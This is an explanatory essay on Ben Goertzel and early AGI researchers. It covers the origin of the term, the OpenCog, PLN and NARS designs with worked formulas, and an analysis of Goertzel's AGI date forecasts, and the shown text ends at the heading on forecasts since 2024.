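# Ben Goertzel's Case for Building AGI and the Short Timelines of AGI Researchers

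## Who are the AGI researchers, and what did they set out to do?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can learn and perform the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Ben Goertzel, an American computer scientist born in 1966, popularised the term and has spent more than three decades trying to build such a system. Since the early 2000s, he and a small circle of researchers have argued that AGI is an engineering goal that a team could reach within years or a few decades by working on it directly. Few of their colleagues took this seriously at first. By late 2026, the heads of some of the largest AI companies routinely used the term, and a few said that AGI had already arrived.

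This may partly vindicate Goertzel and his colleagues, but calling it a vindication means answering three questions at once: whether their dates were right, whether the machines they designed would have worked, and whether AGI took as long as it did because hardly anyone would fund it. They could have predicted the date correctly even if their designs would not have worked.

### Narrow AI and the goal the field set aside

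Nearly all the AI of the 1990s and 2000s was narrow AI, meaning software for one kind of task. IBM's introduction to the subject gives chess, medical diagnosis, forecasting and driving as examples. How well a system performs is separate from how many things it can do. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* in September 2026, while the first large language models (neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text, used in systems such as ChatGPT) were general but barely articulate.

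The AGI researchers distinguished general systems from narrow ones by their ability to learn. A narrow system has the skills its programmers gave it. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) called instead for a system that picks up new skills by itself, in pursuit of changing goals, and keeps adjusting what it knows as its surroundings change. How much it knows at any moment is secondary. Voss admitted that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would not have become chess champion if its designers had also wanted it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose patients.

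That partly explains why the field went narrow. AI began in the 1950s with the goal of building a thinking machine. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he still updates, Wang (2007) recounts that several ambitious projects failed to produce one. In the 1970s and 1980s, mainstream researchers turned to special-purpose solutions to specific problems, partly because they had seen how hard the original problem was. This brought results, but Wang thinks it also left a collection of loosely related subfields with no common foundation. He wrote bluntly in a 2006 paper, *Artificial Intelligence*, that AI at the time was not what it should be. Goertzel told Musser that people who even talked about building real thinking machines in those years were seen as nutcases.

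Voss often heard that surely everyone in AI was already working towards general intelligence. He agreed that work on separate, narrow tasks would eventually converge on it, but he expected the process to be long and inefficient because very few people were asking what general intelligence is or what it requires.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, shared the outsiders' discontent. He complained in an interview published in 2000 that the field had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". Wang dates a wider revival of interest, both inside and outside the mainstream, to about 2004 to 2007. Goertzel (2007) estimated that at least 50 of the 2,000 AI researchers at a conference (2.5 per cent) now wanted to talk about human-level intelligence, whereas five years earlier the big conferences had held no session on it. It is fair to say that the field dropped its founding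 goal in practice, though its members may still have privately hoped to achieve it.

### Where the name came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, written in 1997 at the University of Maryland for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud worried that countries whose arms factories ran without people could rearm so fast that each would feel pressure to strike first. By advanced artificial general intelligence he meant systems that match or outdo the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a person in almost any industrial or military job. He cared about whether a machine could do work such as running a mine or planning a battle, and did not require it to be conscious or resemble a brain.

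Goertzel did not know of that paper when he went looking for a name. As he tells it in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. Their working title was "Real AI", which he knew would cause trouble, so he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not much love the phrase but liked the alternatives less. The editors objected to "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using, because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. "General intelligence" also recalled the *g* factor, which IQ tests are supposed to measure.

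By August 2002 Voss was using the new term, in a chapter for a book he still called *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. Springer published the hardcover on 30 November 2006 with a 2007 copyright date, which is why accounts of its year differ (Goertzel remembered 2005). In the publisher's description, Goertzel and Pennachin "christen" a body of research that, they write, had no name before. They distinguish it from ordinary AI by its explicit focus on engineering general intelligence "in the short term", so the short timeline was part of how they introduced the field.

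In January 2026, Goertzel (2026) looked back twenty years to "when I first coined the term" in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*. This contradicts his earlier account. When asked whether he had invented the term, he used to answer "not quite!", and he credited Legg with suggesting it and Gubrud with using it earlier. Goertzel did ask for a name, choose this one, put it on a book cover and gather a research community under it. The slip is small, but it is a reason to prefer documents from the time over later recollections when establishing what he predicted.

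### The people

Goertzel came to AI from mathematics, and since the late 1990s he has mostly led organisations trying to build the AGI he was forecasting. His CV (Goertzel, 2021) lists a 1989 doctorate from Temple University in Philadelphia, with a dissertation on global optimisation, the search for the best of a great many possible solutions. He taught mathematics, computer science and psychology at universities in the United States, New Zealand and Australia until 1997, then founded Webmind, a start-up where Pennachin ran research and development from 1998 to 2001. Webmind was followed by Novamente, a company that set out to develop and sell AGI technology, and then by OpenCog, an open-source project with the same aim. Goertzel was also chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, the maker of the humanoid robot Sophia. He later founded SingularityNET, which uses blockchains to offer AI services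 without a central owner, and he is now also chief executive of the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance.

Four other researchers recur in this story. Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000, a mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent that no real computer could run. Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence with Hutter and later co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory. Pei Wang, of Temple University, built NARS, a reasoning system for situations where knowledge and computing resources are always insufficient. Peter Voss was building a series of proof-of-concept prototypes and kept commercial work separate. In 2002, he thought existing hardware and software were good enough for practical AGI, given the right design.

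### The workshop, the conference and the Society

These people and others met under the new name on 20 and 21 May 2006 in Bethesda, Maryland. Bruce Klein, the president of Novamente, organised the workshop with Goertzel, and about 40 researchers came. Goertzel called it probably the first large-scale collision between academic AI and "radical futurists". The academic side included Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis and, from industry, Sam Adams, who led an IBM project called Joshua Blue. The futurists included Hugo de Garis, who wanted to evolve artificial brains directly in hardware, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was already writing about how to make advanced AI friendly to people. Goertzel knew the futurist world well. *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, an interview by Shapira, discusses the early enthusiasts in two online futurist circles, the Extropians and SL4. In Bethesda,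 he was surprised by how small the gap between the two groups was, since many of the academics cared more about superhuman AI than they liked to admit at work.

The AGI researchers did not agree on what AGI was or how to get it. According to Wang, they shared the opinion that researchers should study intelligence as a whole, not one function at a time. In their introduction to the proceedings, *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Wang (2007) answered common objections: that AGI is impossible, that there is no such thing as general intelligence, that it is too early to try, that AGI is hype, and that it is dangerous.

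While the mainstream remained unpersuaded, the group built its own institutions. It held its first full conference at the University of Memphis in 2008 and has held one every year since. It started a journal in 2009, with Wang as editor. The AGI Society, the non-profit that runs both, was registered in 2011. Goertzel chairs it and Wang is vice chair.

AGI researchers still had ties to the wider AI field. *Report on the Sixth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (Kühnberger, Rudolph and Wang, 2013) notes that the conference series had run from the start in cooperation with AAAI, the main American association for AI research, and that the 2013 meeting in Beijing shared its location with one of the field's biggest conferences. Google hosted the 2011 meeting at its headquarters, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave a keynote in 2014. That year, *Artificial General Intelligence*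 (Goertzel, 2014) described a broad community devoted to the "original ambitious goals" of AI.

"AGI researchers" here means this community, not AI researchers at large or the staff of companies such as OpenAI, who took up the term later. This matters for forecasts because people who devote their careers to AGI have presumably already decided that it is possible, and probably that it is not far off.

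### What would count as AGI

Several related terms refer to different events, so forecasts of them are not interchangeable. Human-level AI, the threshold used in most surveys, is roughly an AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Goertzel dislikes the phrase. In his 2007 talk, he said that it sets the goal too low and that it is unclear what "level" would mean for a mind quite unlike a human one.

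Superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. The argument that it would soon follow human-level AI goes back to a 1964 essay by the mathematician I. J. Good. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) quotes and discusses the essay. Good reasoned that a machine far better than every person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than people can, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Futurists call the resulting period of rapid change the Singularity, a term that Gubrud's paper takes from the writer Vernor Vinge. AGI researchers have generally found the argument convincing, so many regard human-level AI as a brief stage on the way to superintelligence.

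AGI itself is the hardest term to define. Wang distinguishes several meanings of the "G". Some people mean a system that can solve every problem people can solve, and by that definition large language models look like the right approach. AIXI fits a broader definition, which covers every problem that any computer could solve. Wang's own NARS fits a more modest one, in which the system can *try* any problem it can represent but may not succeed. In 2007 he and Goertzel settled on the potential to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper experience".

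The companies have added their own definitions. TechRadar's *How Arthur C Clarke predicted the rise of AGI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as a highly autonomous system that beats humans at most economically valuable work. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says AGI must have the full cognitive range of the human brain, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared AGI achieved under a much looser working definition, which an AI agent could meet with one briefly viral app worth a billion dollars.

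Suppose someone in 2006 forecast AGI within twenty years, and in 2026 there is a machine that can take an open problem in mathematics and return a correct proof by evening. The same machine is put to work in an accounts office. On the first morning a colleague explains how the firm handles late invoices, and the machine handles them properly for the rest of the day. But its experiences don't change it. After a month of corrections, when a school-leaver with no gift for mathematics would know the job, it still makes the mistakes of the first morning unless somebody writes out every lesson for it again.

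By Voss's definition the forecast has failed, however good the proofs are, because the machine cannot acquire a skill and keep it. It also fails by Wang and Goertzel's definition, because the machine cannot use experience. Hassabis would have to say the machine is not AGI, since learning on the job is part of what human brains do. Under OpenAI's definition, the result is unclear until someone works out how much paid work consists of tasks that an employer can spell out in advance. Huang's definition does not rule out calling the machine AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who told Musser that AGI came when machines began to have language, would say that the forecaster had been too cautious.

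The mathematical half of the example is realistic. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) cites a score of 97.6 per cent by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics test, though it also concedes that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. The founders of the field never expected to settle the definition of AGI in advance, and Wang and Goertzel's introduction to a 2012 volume on the field's foundations treats the precise definition as part of what the field studies. That is reasonable for a young science, but two speakers at the same AGI conference could name the same year for AGI's arrival and mean quite different machines.

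## How did they think general intelligence could be engineered?

Goertzel (2007) compared two routes to AGI in a talk early that year. Builders could learn how the brain works and copy it in a machine, or they could use cognitive science as a loose guide and build a mind from computer science algorithms. He considered the first route almost certain to work eventually, because a machine that does everything a brain does must be intelligent. But neuroscientists did not understand higher-level thinking, the part an AGI builder needs most, and he guessed that copying the brain would take until about 2040. He thought the second route was riskier, since the builders might not be clever enough or might choose a bad design. But it did not depend on advances in neuroscience, and he thought a concerted, well-funded effort could quite possibly produce powerful AGI by 2020.

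This faster route rested on the strong claim that the algorithms a mind needs largely exist and only need to be connected properly. In *Ben Goertzel*, an interview by Nason (2007), Goertzel blamed the failure of most earlier AGI projects on wrong concepts rather than slow hardware or lack of money. He said his company, Novamente, now had a sound design that would run on the computers of the time, and that finding such a design was the hard part. The team still had to finish the software and teach it, perhaps in a virtual world such as Second Life, where millions of people could instruct what he called a "dumb baby AI". He saw no reason to copy the brain closely even if neuroscience allowed it, since people often misjudge probabilities even when they have all the information they need.

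### Why a mind would need many parts

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter started from a much simpler picture. In 2007 they proposed a formula for the intelligence of any agent, the universal intelligence measure:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

Here π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing actions based on what has happened so far. An environment μ is anything a computer program could simulate that gives the agent observations and rewards, such as a maze or a chess opponent. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. The agent's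 intelligence, Υ, is the sum of its weighted expected rewards across all environments.

A program that wins every game of chess but earns no reward in any other environment therefore scores only the weight of the chess environment, which is tiny. An agent that does moderately well in thousands of simple environments scores much higher, so the formula distinguishes general from narrow AI. Goertzel describes the measure loosely as the average complexity of the goals a system can achieve. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) recall in *OpenCog Hyperon* that he gave a similar definition in 1991, the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. He later came to doubt that AGI needed a crisp definition. The Legg-Hutter measure is crisp but hard to use, because no algorithm can compute K for every environment and K's value depends on the choice of programming language.

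AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, gets the highest possible score. It considers every program that could have produced what it has observed so far, gives the shorter ones more weight, and takes the action with the best expected reward. Goertzel notes that with nearly infinite computing resources, a very brief program would be enough for a nearly optimal agent. This doesn't imply a date for AGI. AGI might be one good idea away if someone could find an approximation to AIXI that needs little computing power, but without such an approximation nobody can build the machine the formula describes.

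Goertzel thought a real mind has to be complicated because computing power is limited. He told Nason that each of Novamente's three main algorithms could in principle produce a thinking machine by itself. In practice none of them would, because the number of combinations to consider grows exponentially as problems get harder. Computer scientists call this a combinatorial explosion. A planner choosing among ten options at each of twelve steps, for example, has a trillion possible plans.

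A mind with limited computing power has to take shortcuts, and a shortcut that works well for one kind of knowledge can be useless for another. People can deduce a new fact from two others, but they learn to throw a ball by trial and adjustment. Goertzel (2009), in *Cognitive synergy*, therefore proposed that any general intelligence with feasible resources must have different ways of creating knowledge for its different kinds of memory: facts, skills, sensations and past episodes, attention, and goals. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) adds that limits on energy, space and processing time shape these specialised algorithms, and that each needs access to the others' internal states so it can help when they get stuck.

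Goertzel calls this mutual help cognitive synergy. A process that gets stuck passes its partial result to another process, which works on it by different means and returns something useful. Goertzel (2017) formalized the idea in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*. He defined "stuckness" mathematically and said that two processes have synergy when they can help each other out of it.

Suppose that, through synergy, a second process can rule out seven of the ten options at every step. Only 531,441 of the trillion plans remain, which a computer can check quickly. But if the plan needs twenty-four steps, about 282 billion remain. This kind of help delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it, and Goertzel accepted this when he told Nason that his design would avoid explosions except on very, very large and complex problems. His approach works only if the problems that people solve are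 not among those exceptions, which he argued but had not proved. Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues present synergy as a hypothesis about what could serve as a foundation for AGI in *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning*.

### OpenCog's shared memory

Goertzel's first attempt at such a mind, Webmind, was a population of software agents that he hoped to spread across the internet. Novamente's engine instead had one central store of knowledge, and a set of cognitive processes took turns working on it, which suited ordinary computers better. In 2008 the team released much of this software as OpenCog, a platform on which people can try various designs for a mind. Goertzel's own design is called CogPrime.

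The central store, the Atomspace, is a network of nodes, which stand for things and ideas, and links, which stand for the relations between them. Both are called Atoms. A link can join any number of Atoms, including other links. Unlike an ordinary network, the Atomspace can therefore record that the dog saw that the ball was near the teacher, because the link for seeing can point to the link for being near. Each Atom can carry numbers for how likely it is to be true and how much attention it deserves. When one process gets stuck, the others can work on its partial results because they are already in the Atomspace.

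### One step of reasoning, with numbers

Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) is the reasoning component of OpenCog. Classical logic deals with statements that are either true or false, but nearly everything a person believes about the world is uncertain. In *Probabilistic Logic Networks*, Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues wanted a logic that could handle guesses and analogies as well as proofs. They regard reasoning in this broad sense as the framework underlying all thought, including thought that people usually call irrational.

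PLN's basic deduction infers "A is C" from "A is B" and "B is C". Suppose a garden camera has taken 1,000 photographs. A bird appears in 200 of them, something is in flight in 300, and 180 show a bird in flight. The camera took 100 of the photographs at dawn, and 80 of those show a bird. Nobody has counted how many of the dawn photographs show something in flight, so PLN has to estimate the number.

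Call the dawn photographs A, the bird photographs B and the flight photographs C. The strength sAB is the share of A that is also B, here 0.8, and sBC is 0.9. The shares of all photographs that are B and C are sB = 0.2 and sC = 0.3. The rule is:

sAC = sAB·sBC + (1 − sAB)(sC − sB·sBC)/(1 − sB)

The first term, for dawn photographs with a bird, is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The second term is for dawn photographs without a bird, which are 0.2 of the dawn total. Among all birdless photographs, the share with something in flight (presumably bats and insects) is (0.3 − 0.18)/0.8 = 0.15, so the second term is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. The estimate is 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75, or 75 of the 100 dawn photographs.

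This figure assumes independence, meaning that among the photographs with birds, those taken at dawn are as likely as the rest to show flight, and the same holds among the photographs without birds. If birds mostly sit on the feeder at dawn, the estimate is too high. The counts alone only narrow the true share to between 60 and 100 per cent. Goertzel and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which both premises have a strength of 0.5 and the true answer can be anything from 0 to 1.

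They still have a good reason to assume independence. Averaging the answers over every possible arrangement of A, B and C that fits the known numbers gives the same formula, so independence follows if a reasoner knows nothing else and treats all those arrangements as equally likely. PLN also has an alternative rule, which assumes that concepts are compact regions in a space of features, like circles on a map, and gives 0.72 for the photographs. Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, calls the compact-region assumption crude and the independence assumption arguably cruder.

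PLN can also show how reliable an estimate such as 0.75 is by attaching a range to it. For example, it might give a 90 per cent probability that the estimate will lie between 0.7 and 0.8 after ten more observations. This matters because errors grow as each deduction builds on the last, and the PLN book devotes a chapter to the problem.

Choosing which deductions to make is harder still, because a large store of facts allows a vast number of them, nearly all pointless. In 2023, fifteen years after the book, Goertzel and colleagues still described this choice as PLN's biggest challenge.

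### Attention and evolving programs

OpenCog's Economic Attention Networks (ECAN) are meant to narrow the choice. Every Atom has a short-term and a long-term importance, which ECAN treats as artificial currencies. Atoms that help reach the system's current goals gain importance and pass some of it along their links. Those with enough short-term importance make up the focus of attention, where other processes can look first. The designers have to tune the flow carefully, or the system's attention will either get stuck or shift too readily.

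Importance is separate from truth. The PLN book gives the example of oxygen and fire. Fire needs oxygen, and the link between them may be very strong, but a system that thought about oxygen every time someone struck a match would waste effort. The link should become important only where oxygen might run short.

The third main algorithm, MOSES, learns procedures. It grew out of a doctoral thesis by Moshe Looks and combines evolution with probability theory. MOSES starts with small candidate programs and scores each one on how well it does the task. It then estimates which parts tend to occur together in the good programs and uses that estimate to generate the next batch. This way, it tests far fewer hopeless candidates than plain evolution by random mutation would.

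In 2023, Goertzel and colleagues on the Hyperon team reprinted tables showing how the processes should help one another. PLN can abandon lines of inference that have low importance, and importance also guides the choices MOSES makes. PLN applies past experience to the search for programs. When a chain of inference stalls, procedure learning can look for new patterns in the data about the concepts involved. For several pairs of processes, the tables list no significant direct synergy.

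### Learning to fetch

The PLN book describes one small task from start to finish. In a simulated world called AGISim, a humanoid agent controlled by Novamente's engine learned to play fetch, with the agent as the dog and an automated teacher as the human. An agent rewarded only for the complete trick would almost never stumble on it, so the teacher first rewarded the agent for lifting the ball. After the agent had learned that, it got a reward only for carrying the ball to the teacher and dropping it there.

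A program called a pattern miner searched the record of past events for frequent sequences. It found that after the agent had gone to the ball and lifted it, it was holding the ball. It also found that a reward tended to follow when the agent had gone to the teacher, was holding the ball and tried to drop it. These patterns went into the Atomspace as links, each with a strength and an amount of evidence.

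PLN then worked backwards from the reward. To get a reward, the agent had to be holding the ball near the teacher and let go of it. To be holding the ball, it had to go to the ball and lift it. The programmers had supplied a general rule that if the agent can do something and tries to, it will later have done it. They also let PLN assume that the agent could perform any of its actions. The resulting plan had four steps: go to the ball, lift it, go to the teacher, and drop it. PLN gave the plan a strength of 0.80 and a weight of evidence of only 0.0099. Another component turned the plan into a procedure and ran it. The agent's perceptions then gave PLN more evidence, and both numbers rose towards 1 as the run continued.

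The experiment relied mainly on PLN, the pattern miner and the component that ran procedures. The complete design also uses ECAN and MOSES. After a reward, ECAN would make the ball and the teacher more important than the scenery, so that PLN would focus on them. If PLN could not find a plan, MOSES could evolve short programs and test them. Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2008) described a similar way of teaching artificial animals in Second Life. A person shows the animal examples of a trick, and the software uses them to estimate how good a candidate program is before the animal performs it. The person's rewards then determine the program's actual score, and the person can correct the animal while it is performing.

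Goertzel and colleagues called the fetch experiment a "smoke test" of whether the parts worked together, and wrote that much simpler systems could play fetch equally well. The agent could already recognise objects and knew how to walk and lift. The plan used four actions, which can form only 256 four-step sequences, so a program could have tried them all. The experiment showed that the parts could exchange information, but not that synergy could overcome a combinatorial explosion, because the problem was too small to have one.

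### Hyperon and its language

By about 2020, OpenCog was hard to use, scaled poorly, and ran far more slowly than the neural networks that some of its developers had begun to connect to it. The developers decided to rebuild it almost from scratch under the name Hyperon. They kept the Atomspace and the plan to run PLN, ECAN and evolutionary learning on it. The main new part was a programming language called MeTTa.

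Goertzel had long advised against inventing a new programming language for AGI, because he had seen researchers set out to create a more convenient one and then spend thirty years of their careers working on languages. Alexey Potapov, one of the main developers, explains that the team created MeTTa anyway because a system can run a rule of reasoning written in Python but cannot reason about it. A MeTTa program consists of Atoms, so it is stored in the Atomspace with everything else the system knows, and other programs can examine and rewrite it.

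The basic operation in MeTTa is to search for a pattern and build something from whatever matches. In Potapov's example, the Atomspace contains three statements: Sam is a frog, Tom is a cat, and Sophia is a robot. A query searches for anything that is a robot and reports "I know" followed by its name, so it finds Sophia and produces a new statement about her. Longer programs chain many such steps. Because a program can match and replace parts of other programs, or of itself, the developers hoped that Hyperon would eventually improve its own methods.

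A robot using Hyperon to play fetch might keep its plan as a MeTTa program and use neural networks to move its arms. Goertzel and colleagues warn that the plan cannot simply issue one command after another, because each movement depends on what comes next. A person grips a ball differently before throwing it than before putting it in a pocket. The networks would therefore need the whole plan to make each movement well. Hyperon would also use large language models to handle language and as one of several memories, but its designers did not believe that a system centred on such models would reach human-level AGI.

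Goertzel's design implied a short timeline because so much of the work seemed to be done. In his 2007 talk, he estimated that Novamente's system was perhaps 40 per cent complete, with three people working on it full time. Goertzel (2012), in *CogPrime Overview*, argued that a finished CogPrime would reach human-level intelligence after a modest amount of experience in a sufficiently rich world. If that is correct, reaching AGI requires finishing the programming and then teaching the system, and an engineer can estimate how long each will take.

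Cognitive synergy makes such estimates less reliable than they look. If the components are powerful only in combination, a system that lacks a few of them may do nothing impressive. This gave Goertzel a fair answer to people who asked why OpenCog had achieved so little beyond some limited uses in processing language and signals. But it also meant that he could learn little from the finished 40 per cent about whether the whole system would think, because the difficult part was the interaction between the components, which nobody could test properly until they were built.

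### Wang's single logic

Pei Wang worked on Novamente with Goertzel and agreed that a mind must cope with scarce resources. He thought a single logic could do this. PLN began as an attempt to capture the main ideas of his Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) within probability theory.

"Non-axiomatic" means that NARS can revise any belief about the world. Each statement has a frequency, the share of the evidence that supports it, and a confidence, c = n/(n + k), where n is the amount of evidence and k is a constant the designer chooses. With k = 1, a single observation gives a confidence of 0.5, nine give 0.9 and ninety-nine give 0.99. Confidence never reaches 1, so later experience can always change a belief.

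NARS uses the same frequency and confidence values to generalise from very little evidence. If it has learned that ravens are black and that ravens are birds, each with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, it can infer that birds are black. This conclusion has a frequency of 1 but a confidence of only 0.81/1.81, or about 0.45, because one kind of bird is weak evidence about all birds. When NARS learns that sparrows are birds but aren't black, it combines the new evidence with the old, and the frequency falls.

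NARS does without some numbers that PLN requires. In the example of the photographs, PLN had to know how common birds and flight were in the whole collection. Outside such tidy cases there may be no good answer. Goertzel points out that "cat" is a more probable term than "hydrogen atom" in everyday life and a much less probable one in cosmic physics, so PLN has to settle on a context before it can reason. The NARS rule for deduction uses only the two premises:

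f = f1·f2/(f1 + f2 − f1·f2), with c = c1·c2·(f1 + f2 − f1·f2)

For premises with frequencies of 0.8 and 0.9, the NARS formula gives 0.72/0.98, or about 0.73, close to PLN's 0.75. If both premises have a confidence of 0.9, the conclusion has a confidence of about 0.79. Goertzel compared the two systems in cases where PLN has almost no information about how common its terms are. PLN's rule then reduces to multiplying the strengths, which gives 0.72, and multiplying the confidences, which gives 0.81. Strength times confidence in PLN and frequency times confidence in NARS both come to 0.583. For deduction, the two products are algebraically equal. For guesses like the one about birds, they are often similar, but once PLN has good estimates of how common its terms are, it relies on Bayes' rule and the two systems' results diverge.

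Goertzel and Wang disagreed more deeply about how much one logic can do. Goertzel made PLN one of several processes in CogPrime because he expected any single method to run into combinatorial explosions. Wang expected reasoning, learning and planning to come from the same set of rules, applied to whatever seemed most urgent in the time available.

Since Wang designed NARS to work with scarce resources, he had no reason to wait for faster computers. His definition of AGI required only that a system be able to try problems, so a working NARS would qualify from the start, even if it knew less than a toddler. How soon it could do an adult's work would depend on its education, and his theory includes no estimate of how long that would take.

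## What dates has Goertzel given, and on what conditions?

Goertzel has given delivery dates for AGI since at least 2001, which was natural because he thought of it as a software project whose design he already had. The table lists his main forecasts. Its last column gives the horizon, the number of years from when he made the forecast to the date he predicted.

| Made | Date named | What was to arrive | Condition | Horizon |
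|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2001 | 2002–2004 | A Webmind program that converses intelligently | None | 1–3 years |
| March 2001 | 2003–2007 | A version that improves its own code | None | 2–6 years |
| April 2001 | About 2005 | A version competitive with people overall | New funding for the team | About 4 years |
| 2006 | 2016 | A "positive Singularity" | "If we really, really try" | 10 years |
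| Early 2007 | 2012 | AGI from Novamente | Enough funding, and everything goes right | 5 years |
| Early 2007 | 2020 | Powerful AGI by computer science methods | A concerted, funded effort | 13 years |
| Early 2007 | About 2040 | AGI by emulating the brain | No other route gets there first | 33 years |
| 2009 | 2016 | A positive Singularity | As in 2006 | 7 years |
| 2018 | Before 2028 | Human-level AI | None | Under 10 years |
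| 2018 | 8 December 2026 | Human-level AI | None (half a joke) | 8 years |
| Early 2024 | 2029 or 2030, possibly 2027 | Human-level AGI | None | 5–6 years, possibly 3 |
| January 2026 | 2027–2028 | Human-level AGI | None | 1–2 years |
| Spring 2026 | 2029, give or take (2027–2032) | Human-level AGI | None | 3 years |

Some of Goertzel's dates are unconditional predictions, while others hold only if something else happens first, such as a large investment. A date can also be closer to a target when it is used to urge people to act. His best-known date, ten years from 2006, was a bit of each, so how badly it missed depends on how one reads it.

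### The Webmind dates

Goertzel made some of his boldest predictions at Webmind. *Digital Intuition*, by Goertzel, Wang and colleagues, described a team of about 45 scientists, engineers and testers who had written nearly all the code for a complete mind. In March 2001, Goertzel estimated that they would finish a program capable of highly intelligent conversation in one to three years, and that one to three years later a second version would understand mathematics and improve its own source code. He set no conditions on these dates, but he called the predictions "very gutsy claims" and acknowledged that similar ones had gone unfulfilled throughout the history of AI.

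The existing software, version 0.5, ran too slowly for most products, and its hundreds of interacting parameters made it hard to tune. The team expected three to six months of redesign to make it several orders of magnitude faster.

Webmind closed on 2 April 2001. A week later, in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) admitted that real machine intelligence was taking longer than he had first projected. He had started in business with a theoretical design, a few simple prototypes, and no experience of large-scale software engineering.

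The same month, in *The Webmind AI Engine*, Goertzel (2001) expected the remaining team to finish a first version in 18 to 24 months if it found funding. This version would be "significantly stupider than humans overall". One competitive with people might follow within a couple of years, or about 2005, and a dramatically smarter one a few years later. The bankruptcy had made his forecast conditional, but it had not made him more cautious about how long the work would take, since his upper limit for the first version fell from three years to two.

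### "If we really, really try"

In 2006, Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". A positive Singularity is one that turns out well for people, so he meant more than building AGI. At the 2007 Singularity Summit, a futurist conference, he shortened the ten years to nine. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that at the 2009 summit he gave himself seven years and ended by saying the work needed money and C++ programmers.

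Goertzel's estimates of ten, nine and seven years all lead to 2016, so he was counting down to a fixed date. This fits badly with his condition. If he meant ten years of serious effort, and that effort had not begun by 2009, his estimate that year should still have been ten years.

In his 2007 talk *Brain Modeling versus Computer Science Approaches to AGI*, Goertzel also gave 2020 as a date for AGI. He said he had no time to explain his reasoning and that the number would seem to come out of a hat. He liked the sound of "twenty, twenty". He thought Novamente could build AGI in five years with enough funding and if everything went right. He also said that it is much easier to predict what will happen than when, and that even Microsoft could not tell how long the next version of Windows would take.

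Within about a year, Goertzel had named 2012, 2016 and 2020 for AGI or something beyond it, on vague conditions. He probably hadn't calculated any of these dates. The 2020 date lasted longest, and in the early 2010s OpenCog's roadmap still listed "Full-On Human Level AGI" for 2019 to 2021.

### Can a date like this be wrong?

In a 2010 essay, Goertzel compared his ten-year date to an athlete's expectation of winning. All eight runners in an Olympic final may expect to win, though at least seven will probably lose. Nobody would conclude that the losers are bad at estimating probabilities, because their confidence helped them run faster and they never offered it as an estimate. If Goertzel meant his date in the same way, he did not make a false prediction, even though he missed the date in 2016.

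A runner's confidence rests on the belief that she is fast enough to have a chance, and that belief can be false. A weekend jogger with the same confidence in the same race would be mistaken. Goertzel's date rested on the belief that a team making a full effort could build AGI in ten years, which was either true or false in 2006, whether or not anyone funded the attempt.

If the date was never an estimate, as the comparison suggests, it cannot count as a failed prediction. But Goertzel also could not have claimed to have foreseen AGI if a laboratory had produced it in 2016. And someone deciding in 2009 whether to give him money needed an estimate.

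The date is easier to test as a conditional forecast, though the result depends on the wording. If a donor had paid for everything Novamente wanted in 2007 and there was still no AGI in 2012, that would not have disproved Goertzel's five-year forecast, because it also required everything to go right, and evidently something had not. The 2020 forecast doesn't have that condition, but Goertzel said only that AGI "could quite possibly" arrive by then, so a well-funded failure would have counted against the forecast without refuting it. No such effort took place, which leaves open whether one would have brought AGI sooner.

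By 2018, Goertzel had dropped the condition. Robitzski, in *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans*, quotes him at a conference in Prague that year, where he said he believed human-level AI was less than ten years away. He still based this on his view that the core algorithms already existed. His prediction will be wrong if there is no human-level AI by some time in 2028.

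On the last day of the conference, speakers gave dates almost entirely for fun. Goertzel named 8 December 2026, his 60th birthday, and said he would delay AGI until then to have a great party. Robitzski warned readers to take these answers with "an entire shaker of salt". Scoring the birthday as a forecast would be unfair, although it falls within the ten years he had given seriously.

### The dates since 2024

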